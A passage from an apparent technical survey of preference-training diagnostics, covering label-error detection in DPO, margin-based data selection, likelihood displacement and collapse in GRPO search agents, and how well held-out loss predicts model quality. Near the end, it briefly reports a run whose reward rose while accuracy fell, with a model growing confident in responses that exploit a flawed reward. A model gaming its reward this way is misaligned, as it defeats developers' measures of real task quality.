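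Those percentages include false alarms and leave out errors that the tool missed, so they are not error rates. If 48 percent of the Stanford labels were wrong, they would be barely better than coin flips. It is at least as likely that the tool can't predict which answers Reddit users prefer. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a different check and found that 20 to 30 percent of pairs in popular datasets contradict a reward model's scores. It treats these pairs as inconsistent and removes them, but the reward model will also be wrong about some of them.

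### A test with planted flips

To measure how well margins find errors, Luo and colleagues flipped a known share of labels and trained with a method called RW-DPO. It gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, and models the probability of the recorded label as

w · σ(margin) + (1 − w) · σ(−margin)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 swaps its label. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the margin is clearly negative. Margins grow during training, so a fixed cutoff would flag more and more pairs. The method therefore measures each margin relative to the spread of recent margins.

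In simulations, where a simple linear model generated the preferences, the method worked very well on obvious errors. When flips occurred only in pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction, it detected 95 percent of them and flagged 0.8 percent of the clean pairs, so 91 percent of its flags were correct. When Luo and colleagues lowered the minimum margin to 1.5, it detected 70 percent of the flips.

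The language-model test was much harder. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for two epochs on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, flipping labels at random. The table gives the percentages from the second epoch.

| Labels flipped | Flipped pairs caught | Clean pairs flagged | Flagged pairs that were flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8 | 10.8 | 24 |
| 20 | 30.7 | 11.4 | 40 |
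| 30 | 29.6 | 12.9 | 50 |

Flagging pairs at random would give 10, 20 and 30 percent in the last column, so the margins contain some information about which labels were flipped. But flagging by margin missed about 70 percent of the flipped labels. Dropping every flagged pair from the 10-percent dataset would still leave 7.9 percent of the remaining labels flipped. The true precision may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because UltraFeedback has errors of its own and some flagged pairs counted as clean may be mislabeled. Using larger models might also reveal more flips.

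RW-DPO still produced better responses than DPO. The next table gives win rates, in percent, against a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels, as judged by a reward model. It includes *PLC-DPO* (2026), which uses the margin to estimate whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied, and blends the losses for the three cases.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
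| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Both methods may help mainly by limiting the influence of pairs that the model strongly contradicts, whether or not the labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues' other measurements are inconsistent with both methods succeeding by finding the flipped labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections over flipped and clean pairs about as evenly as chance would, yet it matched RW-DPO, which concentrated its corrections on flipped pairs. Both methods also beat DPO when there were no planted flips.

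Reward accuracy was a misleading measure of the damage. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 30 percent, DPO's accuracy on clean held-out pairs fell only from 66.7 to 65.3 percent, while its win rate fell by more than 15 points. At the 30 percent flip rate, RW-DPO had only 61.2 percent accuracy but the highest win rate in the table. Im and Li measured robustness by reward accuracy and not by the quality of generated text, so this also limits what their results imply.

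### Changing the target instead of the dataset

A developer can also use per-pair margins to change how strongly each pair influences training, without deciding which labels are wrong. Some losses subtract a target from the margin:

loss = −log σ(margin − target)

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair its own target margin, which is higher for pairs the model already separates clearly and lower for pairs with margins near zero. A penalty keeps the targets from differing too much.

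Suppose two pairs have margins of 2.0 and 0, and both have a target of 0.5. Their gradient weights are 0.18 and 0.62. If the targets change to 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, the weights become 0.23 and 0.55. The ambiguous pair, with a margin of 0, then has 2.4 times the weight of the other pair, down from 3.4 times. Sun and colleagues show that adjusting targets this way approximates label smoothing, which treats each label as possibly wrong, with more smoothing for pairs with smaller margins.

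They added the method to SimPO and trained each model on its own responses, with a reward model choosing the best and worst of five. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 6.5 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 34.1 to 39.0 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. These gains are useful, but the experiment doesn't show that the pairs with low targets had bad labels, because nobody planted errors in the data.

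*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* takes its margin targets from outside the model, using judgments of which of two pairs shows the stronger preference. One way of sampling these comparisons made the model rank familiar preference pairs more accurately but generate worse responses. Random sampling improved the responses relative to DPO baselines. In the planted-flip test too, the method that ranked pairs more accurately did not produce better responses.

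### Dropping hard pairs

Gao and colleagues argue that pairs beyond a model's ability harm training even when their labels are correct. To find these pairs, they split the dataset in half, trained a copy of the model on each half with DPO, and measured each copy's loss on the half it had not seen. They repeated this for three different splits and averaged each pair's losses. On UltraFeedback, they kept the half of the pairs with the lowest losses, which are those with the largest positive margins, and trained on them from easiest to hardest.

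This method, Selective DPO, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 15.1 percent to 27.1 percent for Mistral-7B-SFT, and from 18.2 to 24.9 percent for Llama-3-8B-SFT. The DPO scores came from an earlier paper, so some of the difference could be due to tuning. In Gao and colleagues' own runs, adding the difficult pairs to the training data lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 percentage points across four models. Shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results to sorting them, so leaving out the difficult pairs mattered more than the order of the easy ones.

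To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabeled, Gao and colleagues swapped the labels of the hardest 40 percent. This didn't help, and they concluded that label errors were not the main problem. But if a third of those labels had been wrong, swapping them all would have left two thirds wrong, so the result is weak evidence. A second test is more informative because it swapped only the labels that contradicted a reward model's scores. This raised length-controlled win rates by less than 1 point, although the reward model could have missed many errors.

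The paper's best evidence that difficulty depends on the model comes from three Qwen-2.5 models trained on a smaller dataset. The optimal share of data to keep rose from 64 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for the 14-billion model. A flipped label would be wrong for models of any size, so labeling errors alone don't easily explain this trend.

### Keeping the hardest pairs

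Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) give the opposite advice in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They kept the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest margins, measured with a separate preference-trained Llama 3 model and its SFT version as the reference, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on those pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
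|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random sample by about 1 point on each dataset. The amount of data mattered little, since ten times as much never beat the random sample by more than 1.3 points and did worse on Skywork. Much of the 10 percent subset's success therefore has little to do with margins.

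Qi and colleagues argue that small margins give the strongest learning signal, because among pairs with nonnegative margins the gradient weight is largest at zero. But those margins come from the model used to select the data. When training starts, Tülu's own margins are all zero, so every pair has the same gradient weight of 0.5.

The "small gap" rule selects pairs by signed margin, so it takes the most negative margins first rather than those closest to zero. In the tests described earlier, implicit rewards ranked between 63 and 77 percent of pairs correctly. If the selecting model was similarly accurate, it would have ranked every pair in its lowest 10 percent against the label.

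A test with explicit reward models suggests that the pairs with the very lowest margins are risky to train on. On Stanford Human Preferences, a reward model scored 62.8 percent on RewardBench after training on the lowest 5 percent of pairs, 70.6 percent with the lowest 10 percent and 71.1 percent with the lowest 15 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for a random 10 percent. The low score at 5 percent could reflect the smaller dataset, but it would also fit a concentration of bad labels among the most negative margins. Length explains part of the benefit of selection. On Skywork, keeping the longest 10 percent of pairs gave 73.0 percent, compared with 71.9 percent for random pairs and 75.9 percent for margin-based selection.

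### Keeping hard pairs but training them differently

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* proposes MixDPO, which ranks pairs by the difference between the dataset's quality scores rather than by a model's margin. It applies DPO to pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.5 and uses SFT on the chosen response for the rest. On UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs, or 12 percent, went to SFT. The table compares the results for Llama-3-8B after SFT, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

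| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |

MixDPO had the best win rates on AlpacaEval 2 but the worst on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult user requests. It was also sensitive to the threshold. When it used SFT on about half of the pairs, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8 percent, about the same as before preference training. Imitating the chosen responses seems to help only in small amounts, which fits the mixed results of adding an SFT term to DPO.

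ComPO, the method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, separates out pairs whose two responses have similar raw log-probabilities under the reference model and trains on the rest with an ordinary preference loss. For the small-gap pairs, it makes small random changes to the output layer's weights, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update. The paper reports higher length-controlled win rates than existing methods on Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

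### Why the advice conflicts

"Small margin" means something different in each study.

| Study | Margin used | What measures it | Fate of the hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Held-out DPO loss | Copies of the model to be trained | Dropped (50% on UltraFeedback) |
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit reward margin | A separate preference-trained model | Kept (lowest 10%), all others dropped |
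| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Difference in quality scores | The LLM that rated the responses | SFT (12%) |
| *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* | Gap in raw log-probabilities | The reference model | Kept, with a different update |

These measures can give completely different results for the same pair. In pair B from the first section, the rejected response's log-probability was 40 nats higher than the chosen response's before training, so the pair would not qualify as small-gap under ComPO. Its implicit reward margin after training was a modest 1.0, yet raters might have scored the two responses far apart. As reported earlier, implicit reward margins correlate only weakly with differences in quality scores. CHES filtering instead uses the similarity of the two responses' embeddings.

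Different definitions probably explain most of the apparent conflict between Qi et al. and MixDPO. When MixDPO compared training on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the pairs with large score differences gave the best results. This is weak evidence about pairs with low implicit reward margins, because many of them could also have large score differences.

Differences in definition explain much less of the conflict between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues. Both rank pairs by an implicit reward margin, and both found that different models produce similar rankings. The pairs that Qi and colleagues keep would probably be among those that Gao and colleagues drop. Both studies used UltraFeedback, but Qi and colleagues' selection only matched training on all the data there. The conflict is therefore strongest on datasets that Gao and colleagues did not test.

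The target models may also matter. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had a broader SFT stage than the models Gao and colleagues used, and a more capable model may benefit from harder pairs. The amount of training also differs, because at the same batch size and number of epochs, 10 percent of the data gives a tenth as many updates. A small subset could therefore do well simply because training stops before the model drifts too far. Qi and colleagues did compare their method with one they attribute to Gao and colleagues, which did no better than random selection. But they kept 10 percent of the data instead of 50, and they describe that method as selecting for large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, while Gao and colleagues selected by held-out loss.

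Response length explains another part of the disagreement. In the MixDPO comparison, Selective DPO nearly doubled DPO's raw win rate, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower than DPO's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Selective DPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.3 percent, against 19.5 percent for DPO. This gap may be due to the settings and not the selection rule, but it shows that the method's benefit doesn't transfer automatically.

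A direct test would compute all four margins for the same dataset, split the pairs into low, middle and high groups by each margin, and train a separate copy of the same model on each group. Every run would use the same number of updates, and the judge would control for length. Deliberately flipping some labels beforehand would show how many of the flipped pairs fall in each group.

A developer can do a smaller version of this for one dataset by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a few hundred pairs that people have already checked. The swapped pairs serve as threshold samples for preference training, and their margins show how low the margin of a typical mislabeled pair falls. People can then review a random sample of 100 pairs that the rule flags, which is enough to estimate the share of bad labels among them to within about 10 percentage points. The developer can use that estimate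 to decide whether to drop the flagged pairs, correct them by hand or leave them alone.

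## Do the same warning signs appear in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from fixed preference pairs. A program scores the responses, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Lowering the probability of an incorrect response could still lower that of a similar correct one, as happens under DPO.

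The main studies of this problem use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model in 2024 and later used for its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the model samples a group of responses, often five or eight. Each response then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training raises or lowers the probability of every token in a response in proportion to that response's advantage. If two of eight responses are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

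Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, showed that when responses are rewarded as correct or incorrect, GRPO is a form of preference optimization between the group's correct and incorrect responses. However, the two methods limit updates differently. In DPO, a pair has less influence on training as its margin grows. GRPO typically stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved 20 percent in the intended direction, but this limit resets with each batch of new responses. If the model keeps writing the same kind of incorrect response, training keeps lowering its probability.

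### What replaces the chosen and rejected curves

In reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalents of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect responses in each batch. These are harder to interpret because the responses change at every step. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time, always in the same words, and later answers it correctly 60 percent of the time, split evenly among 100 wordings. The average log-probability of its correct responses falls from −1.2 to −5.1 even though its accuracy doubles.

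The average log-probability of responses sampled from the model, correct or not, equals the negative of their entropy. A falling log-probability curve may therefore mean only that the model has begun to vary its wording. The curve can also fall because responses have become longer or because the model has started to solve harder questions.

It is more informative to score the same responses just before and just after an update. If Δ is the change in a response's log-probability, then for any prompt

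success rate after / success rate before = average of e^Δ over correct responses

where the average is over correct responses sampled from the model before the update. For small changes, the right-hand side is about 1 plus the average Δ, so an average fall of 0.02 nats lowers the success rate by about 2 percent of its value. Larger changes weaken this link. If there are two equally likely correct responses and one gains 1 nat while the other loses 1.5, the average change is −0.25, but the success rate rises by 47 percent.

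On-policy sampling should make it less common for correct responses to lose probability during training. The gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over all of a model's responses to a prompt, because the probabilities sum to one. The average gradient for correct responses therefore points in the opposite direction from the average for incorrect ones. With unlimited samples, a small enough gradient step on one prompt can't make its correct responses less likely on average. They can still become less likely in real training, which uses small groups, larger steps, optimizers that rescale the gradient, and many prompts at once. In a group of eight, for example, one incorrect response that nearly copies a correct one can have a large effect on the update.

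GRPO also has a reward curve, which measures how well the model's own responses score on the training prompts. DPO's standard metrics don't measure this. A likelihood curve is worth watching in GRPO only if it shows a problem earlier than the reward curve does or helps explain the problem.

### Correct solutions that barely gain probability

Deng, Ren and colleagues named the problem lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when the log-probability of a correct response falls during training or rises by less than some small amount ε. This definition is broader than that of ordinary likelihood displacement, which requires a fall, and how many responses meet it depends on the choice of ε.

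Researchers tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. They applied one GRPO update on a single problem, measured the average change in the log-probability of its correct solutions, and reset the model before the next problem. With the DeepSeek model, correct solutions became less likely for what the researchers call a significant portion of problems. With the Qwen models, the log-probability changed only slightly for many problems. The researchers give no overall percentage.

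When the researchers removed the penalties on incorrect solutions, the correct ones gained several times as much probability on many problems. The most affected problems tended to have incorrect solutions that were nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format. For example, one problem is to count the odd primes below 30. An incorrect solution lists them correctly until the end, where it leaves out 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token in that solution equally, including those in the correct steps.

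The explanation extends the theorem behind the CHES score from pairs of responses to groups. The theorem uses weighted inner products of hidden embeddings, and each weight measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at two positions. If the same token comes next at both positions, the weight is at least 0.25 when the model gave that token a probability of 0.5 each time, and at most 0.0002 when the probability was 0.99. Tokens to which the model gave low probability therefore matter most. A score based on this theorem identified five of the ten most affected problems among 57 from AIME, and six of ten among 47 from MATH. Random selection would find about two in each set.

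The researchers propose calculating how much the penalty on each token in an incorrect solution holds back correct solutions, then weakening the penalty on the tokens where this effect is largest. In the primes example, these tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". When the researchers removed the penalty on such tokens entirely, correct solutions gained more probability than under GRPO on every problem tested. Removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens helped much less.

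The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks after full training runs.

| Model | Training problems | Before | GRPO | GRPO with token remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | MATH | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
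| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The remedy improved every row by 0.8 to 2.4 points, but two of the benchmarks are very small. The 3B model's gain comes almost entirely from five more correct answers on a 40-question test and one more on a 30-question test. The model's accuracy fell on two of the three larger benchmarks.

Making correct solutions more likely was not enough to improve accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8 percent when trained without penalties on incorrect solutions, compared with 41.1 percent with GRPO. Weakening the penalty on every incorrect token, rather than on selected ones, gave 40.0 percent.

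A small gain in the likelihood of correct solutions can be useful when the model gets several attempts at a problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Token Hidden Reward*, extended the token scores to correct solutions. Giving more weight to tokens that raise the likelihood of correct solutions improved accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token. Doing the reverse improved Pass@K, the chance of solving a problem in at least one of K attempts, because it left more probability for other solutions. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, also improved Pass@K by giving more weight to the penalties on incorrect responses.

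### The collapse of search agents

The consequences can be much worse when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Search-R1, a method for training models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With plain GRPO, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and 7B all collapsed within 300 steps, and their rewards dropped to zero.

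The run described in most detail had three phases. At first, the reward rose while the log-probability of correct responses stayed nearly level. From about step 60 to step 120, the log-probability declined slowly, but the reward kept rising and the gradient's size stayed stable. After about step 120, the log-probability dropped sharply, the gradient grew rapidly and the reward began to decline. The gradient then exploded and training collapsed. Entropy rose slowly at first and then surged, while response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed.

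The slow decline could partly reflect changes in what the model wrote, so the researchers repeated the single-update test on questions from the first 50 in the training set. Between steps 120 and 140, one update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions that had both correct and incorrect responses.

They explain the collapse by two properties of the incorrect responses:

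- **Similarity to correct responses.** An agent can search well and still answer badly. By step 140, the first search in about 60 percent of incorrect responses retrieved the same documents as a correct response. In one pair, both responses found the winner of a rugby league final, but one answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other only "North Queensland". GRPO rewarded the search in the first response and penalized a nearly identical search in the second.
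- **Low probability.** Search results are unlike the model's own writing, and responses became less likely as the number of searches increased. Incorrect responses were also less likely than correct ones after step 80. Unlikely tokens produce large prediction errors, so penalizing them has a stronger effect on similar correct responses.

The two properties can reinforce each other. As correct responses become less probable, the model samples more unlikely text, and penalizing that text makes correct responses even less probable. Deng, Li and colleagues call this feedback loop a death spiral. Late in training, one response contained a long passage of nonsense before its search query.

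### What the fix says about the cause

Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when training lowers the likelihood of responses with an advantage of zero or more. The penalty is calculated separately for each action, meaning the text the model writes between search results. If an action's total log-probability has fallen, LLDS penalizes the tokens whose log-probability fell. For example, if three tokens change by +0.3, −0.5 and −0.1 nats, the total change is −0.3 and the penalty counts the 0.6 nats of losses. If the first token had gained 0.8 instead, the total would have risen and there would be no penalty.

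The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering datasets. The Search-R1 developers report that the GRPO figures come from the best checkpoints before collapse.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6 | 48.3 |

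A variant that weakened the penalty on final answers raised the 3B base model to 44.0 percent. Most of its gain over plain GRPO came from encouraging the model to search more than once, not from preventing the fall in likelihood.

The strength of the penalty also mattered. In one comparison, plain GRPO collapsed around step 200, a weak penalty delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a penalty 20 times stronger prevented it. This is good evidence that limiting the fall in probability stabilizes training, but weaker evidence that the falling probability caused the collapse, because the penalty also limits how far each update can move the model.

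*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) identifies the cause as a sharp decline in the importance sampling ratio, which compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. Its remedy penalizes token-level divergence between the current and earlier model, and the model trained this way scored 10.6 points higher than Search-R1. Both remedies restrain similar changes, so neither result can establish which explanation is right.

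Other collapses have causes that are easier to see. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) describes agents that stopped answering when no answer earned the same zero reward as a wrong one. Their accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly stable, and small penalties for skipping searches or answers fixed the problem. In *CIGPO* (2026), every response in each group eventually broke the format rules and received the same reward of −2.0. All advantages were then zero, so the model had no signal to help it recover.

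*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) independently supports the role of similarity. In its experiments, agents were trained to do simulated household tasks and shop online. Correct and incorrect attempts had very similar hidden representations, and the log-probability of correct attempts fell during training. Adding a loss that made the two easier to tell apart reduced the instability and raised the shopping success rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 0 to 79.7 percent in a setting where plain GRPO had collapsed. The gain was only 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which had not collapsed.

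### Was the warning early enough?

In the detailed Search-R1 run, the log-probability of correct responses began falling about 60 steps before the reward did. A developer would have had time to act, but stopping at step 60 would have been a mistake because the reward was still improving. It would have been better to save checkpoints more often or try a likelihood penalty. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) warns that such a penalty may limit exploration, so adding one at every small decline could have a downside.

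The single-update test gave less warning. Its clearest result, a drop in likelihood on more than half of the questions, came from steps 120 to 140, when the reward was already starting to decline. The reward began falling before the gradient exploded, so a developer with saved checkpoints could have recovered the best model without tracking likelihood.

But other problems may not show up in the reward curve. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A likelihood curve might not reveal such a problem either, since a model can become more confident in responses that exploit a flawed reward.

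A falling likelihood also produces false alarms. In Li and colleagues' experiments, entropy repeatedly surged as correct attempts lost probability, then subsided as their probability recovered. Most of these episodes did not end in collapse, although some left lasting damage, such as repeated sentences and invented product details. Deng, Li and colleagues recommend monitoring likelihood but give no threshold for distinguishing a temporary fall from the start of a collapse.

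Some failures lower entropy, which makes the model's own responses more likely on average, so a developer watching only for falling likelihood would miss them. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, treats a sustained fall in entropy as a sign of collapse only if the reward has also stopped improving. It then returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes with a lower learning rate and more encouragement to explore. Low entropy alone is not a reliable warning sign, though. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), entropy dropped to 0.04 in one healthy run just before its success rate jumped from 28 to 59 percent.

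Developers could get a clearer signal of harmful updates from numbers the trainer already computes. GRPO often splits a batch of responses into mini-batches and updates the model after each one. Before training on the second mini-batch, it compares the current probability of each response in that mini-batch with its probability before the first update. Averaging the log of this ratio over the correct responses shows how the first update affected responses it did not use. Both probabilities are for the same responses, so changes in wording or question difficulty can't make the average negative. If the average stayed negative over many steps while the reward was still rising, that would be stronger evidence of harmful updates than a decline in the ordinary likelihood curve.

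## How well do these signals predict what the trained model does?

Developers watch the training curves to predict how the trained model will respond. Zhang and Ranganath's case for win rate, described earlier, is a reason to doubt those predictions, because scores on fixed pairs don't reflect how often the model would write those responses.

Their argument also applies to the DPO loss. In the earlier example with three possible responses, training moved their probabilities from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The only preference pair ranked the first response above the second, whose probability fell to 0, so the loss was close to zero and reward accuracy was 100 percent. The curves are the same whether the third response always loses to the other two or always beats them, but the trained model's win rate against the reference model is 37 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the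 second, counting ties as half a win.

Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. First, the pairs don't come from the current model. Even if they were sampled from the model before training, training changes what it writes. Second, even when every pair is a fresh sample from the current model, the loss measures how well the model predicts raters' choices, not how good its responses are. If a model writes only excellent responses of equal quality, raters split evenly between them, so the loss can't fall below 0.693. A model that mixes excellent responses with terrible ones produces pairs with obvious winners, so it can have a lower loss despite writing worse responses.

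Methods that optimize win rate directly should have more informative losses. Zhang and Ranganath used reinforcement learning to train Pythia 2.8B with 36 versions of such an objective on each of two datasets. Lower training loss was associated with a higher test win rate, a relationship very unlikely to be due to chance. The same judge model labeled the preferences and computed the win rates, which made the loss a more reliable guide than it would be in practice. The mathematics shows only that the DPO loss can mislead, so experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

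### Choosing between runs by held-out loss

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested held-out loss on 70 DPO runs. They gave five Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) the same SFT, then trained each on about 259,000 preference pairs for one epoch. Only the learning rate and beta varied between runs of the same model. They scored the trained models on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks in which a judge model compared responses. The other seven used fixed answers or rules and covered science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following.

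The settings strongly affected the results. Among the 4B runs, the best model would beat the worst in about 85 percent of chat comparisons, and the worst runs scored below the SFT model they started from.

Mahadik and colleagues then worked out what a developer would lose by choosing the run with the lowest loss on 1,300 held-out pairs. They put the benchmarks on a common scale, averaged them, and calculated

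regret = (best score − chosen run's score) / (best score − worst score)

Regret is 0 if the rule picks the best run and 1 if it picks the worst. Averaged over the five model sizes, regret was 0.50 on the fixed-answer benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. If scores were spread evenly between the best and worst runs, picking at random would give an average regret of 0.5. For the 0.6B model, the run with the lowest loss had the worst chat score. With the five sizes pooled, the rank correlation between low loss and good scores was 0.10 for fixed-answer benchmarks, 0.18 for chat and 0.14 overall.

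Losses from runs with different betas are not comparable, since beta multiplies every log-probability change in the loss. The researchers therefore also ranked the learning rates separately within each beta. They did the same with reward accuracy on the training pairs, which depends only on the sign of each margin. The table gives rank correlations with the final average over all eleven benchmarks. Positive values for loss mean that lower loss went with better scores. The last column shows how well benchmark scores after 600 steps, about 30 percent of training, predicted the final ranking.

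| Model | Held-out loss, all runs | Held-out loss, beta fixed | Reward accuracy, beta fixed | Benchmarks at 30% of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

Even with beta fixed, the loss was an unreliable predictor. It ranked the learning rates fairly well for the 14B model but in reverse order for the 0.6B model. Reward accuracy predicted the ranking very well for the two smallest models but poorly for the rest, so a developer who checked it on a small model would have trusted it too much on a large one. All of these fixed-beta correlations are imprecise because each beta had only a few learning rates to rank.

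The study tested loss and reward accuracy, but not the curves of chosen and rejected log-probabilities or the margins of individual pairs. It measured each run's held-out loss only once, after training, so the results apply to choosing between runs with different settings, not to deciding when to stop a single run. Mahadik and colleagues released their checkpoints' benchmark scores but not the checkpoints, so testing the other signals on the same runs would probably mean repeating the training.

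Each combination of settings had only one run, so some of the differences between runs are random. The betas were also low, mostly between 0.01 and 0.04, whereas many developers use 0.1. A low beta lets the model drift further from the reference model, and the earlier evidence on over-optimization suggests that loss is especially unreliable when beta is low.

Held-out loss was a better guide in an earlier set of searches by the same researchers. They used an automatic search to minimize held-out loss, trying 20 settings for each model with betas of up to 1. The run with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.16 on fixed-answer benchmarks, 0.39 on chat and 0.21 overall. These runs started from different SFT models, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. A wider search also includes more very bad settings, and avoiding those is enough to keep regret low. Held-out loss may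 therefore be useful for ruling out extreme settings, even if it can't distinguish between reasonable ones. It was less reliable for chat, where the 1.7B model's lowest-loss run ranked 16th of 18.

### Testing the model before training ends

The last column of the table is the most useful result for a developer with a limited budget. Benchmark scores early in a run predicted the final ranking much better than held-out loss at the end of the run. For the 4B model, the run with the best average score at step 600 also ranked first at the end. The settings that worked best for the 1.7B model gave the 4B model almost the worst result among the settings tried on both models.

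Training all 18 of the 4B settings for 30 percent of a run and finishing only the best one takes about as much compute as 6.1 full runs, instead of 18. The comparison somewhat favors benchmarks, because the early and final scores come from the same tests and judges and so share their biases. But those tests also measure something much closer to what the developer wants.

A single early check can be misleading. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine of the settings on UltraFeedback, the chat ranking of the 1.7B runs after about 20 percent of training had a correlation of 0.08 with the final ranking. By 30 percent, the correlation had risen to 0.72. They recommend using early scores to narrow down the candidates but don't propose a fixed stopping point.

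The UltraFeedback runs also show that settings can transfer poorly between datasets. For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine settings on the original dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback, and the best on UltraFeedback was the worst on the original. A threshold for any training curve might be just as specific to the data, so it would need checking on each new dataset.

### The sign of the chosen reward

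The best result for using a likelihood signal to choose a run comes from *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026). Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B as a customer-service agent that uses tools in simulated airline, retail, telecom and banking tasks. The 161 preference pairs came from tasks that the agent had both completed and failed on different attempts. In each pair, the chosen response was the successful attempt's action at the point where the two attempts diverged, and the rejected response was the failed attempt's action at that point.

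Tang trained an agent with each of 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and training length, and ran every agent on all 375 tasks. The table shows the three agents that the paper describes in detail.

| Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Reward accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall score |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
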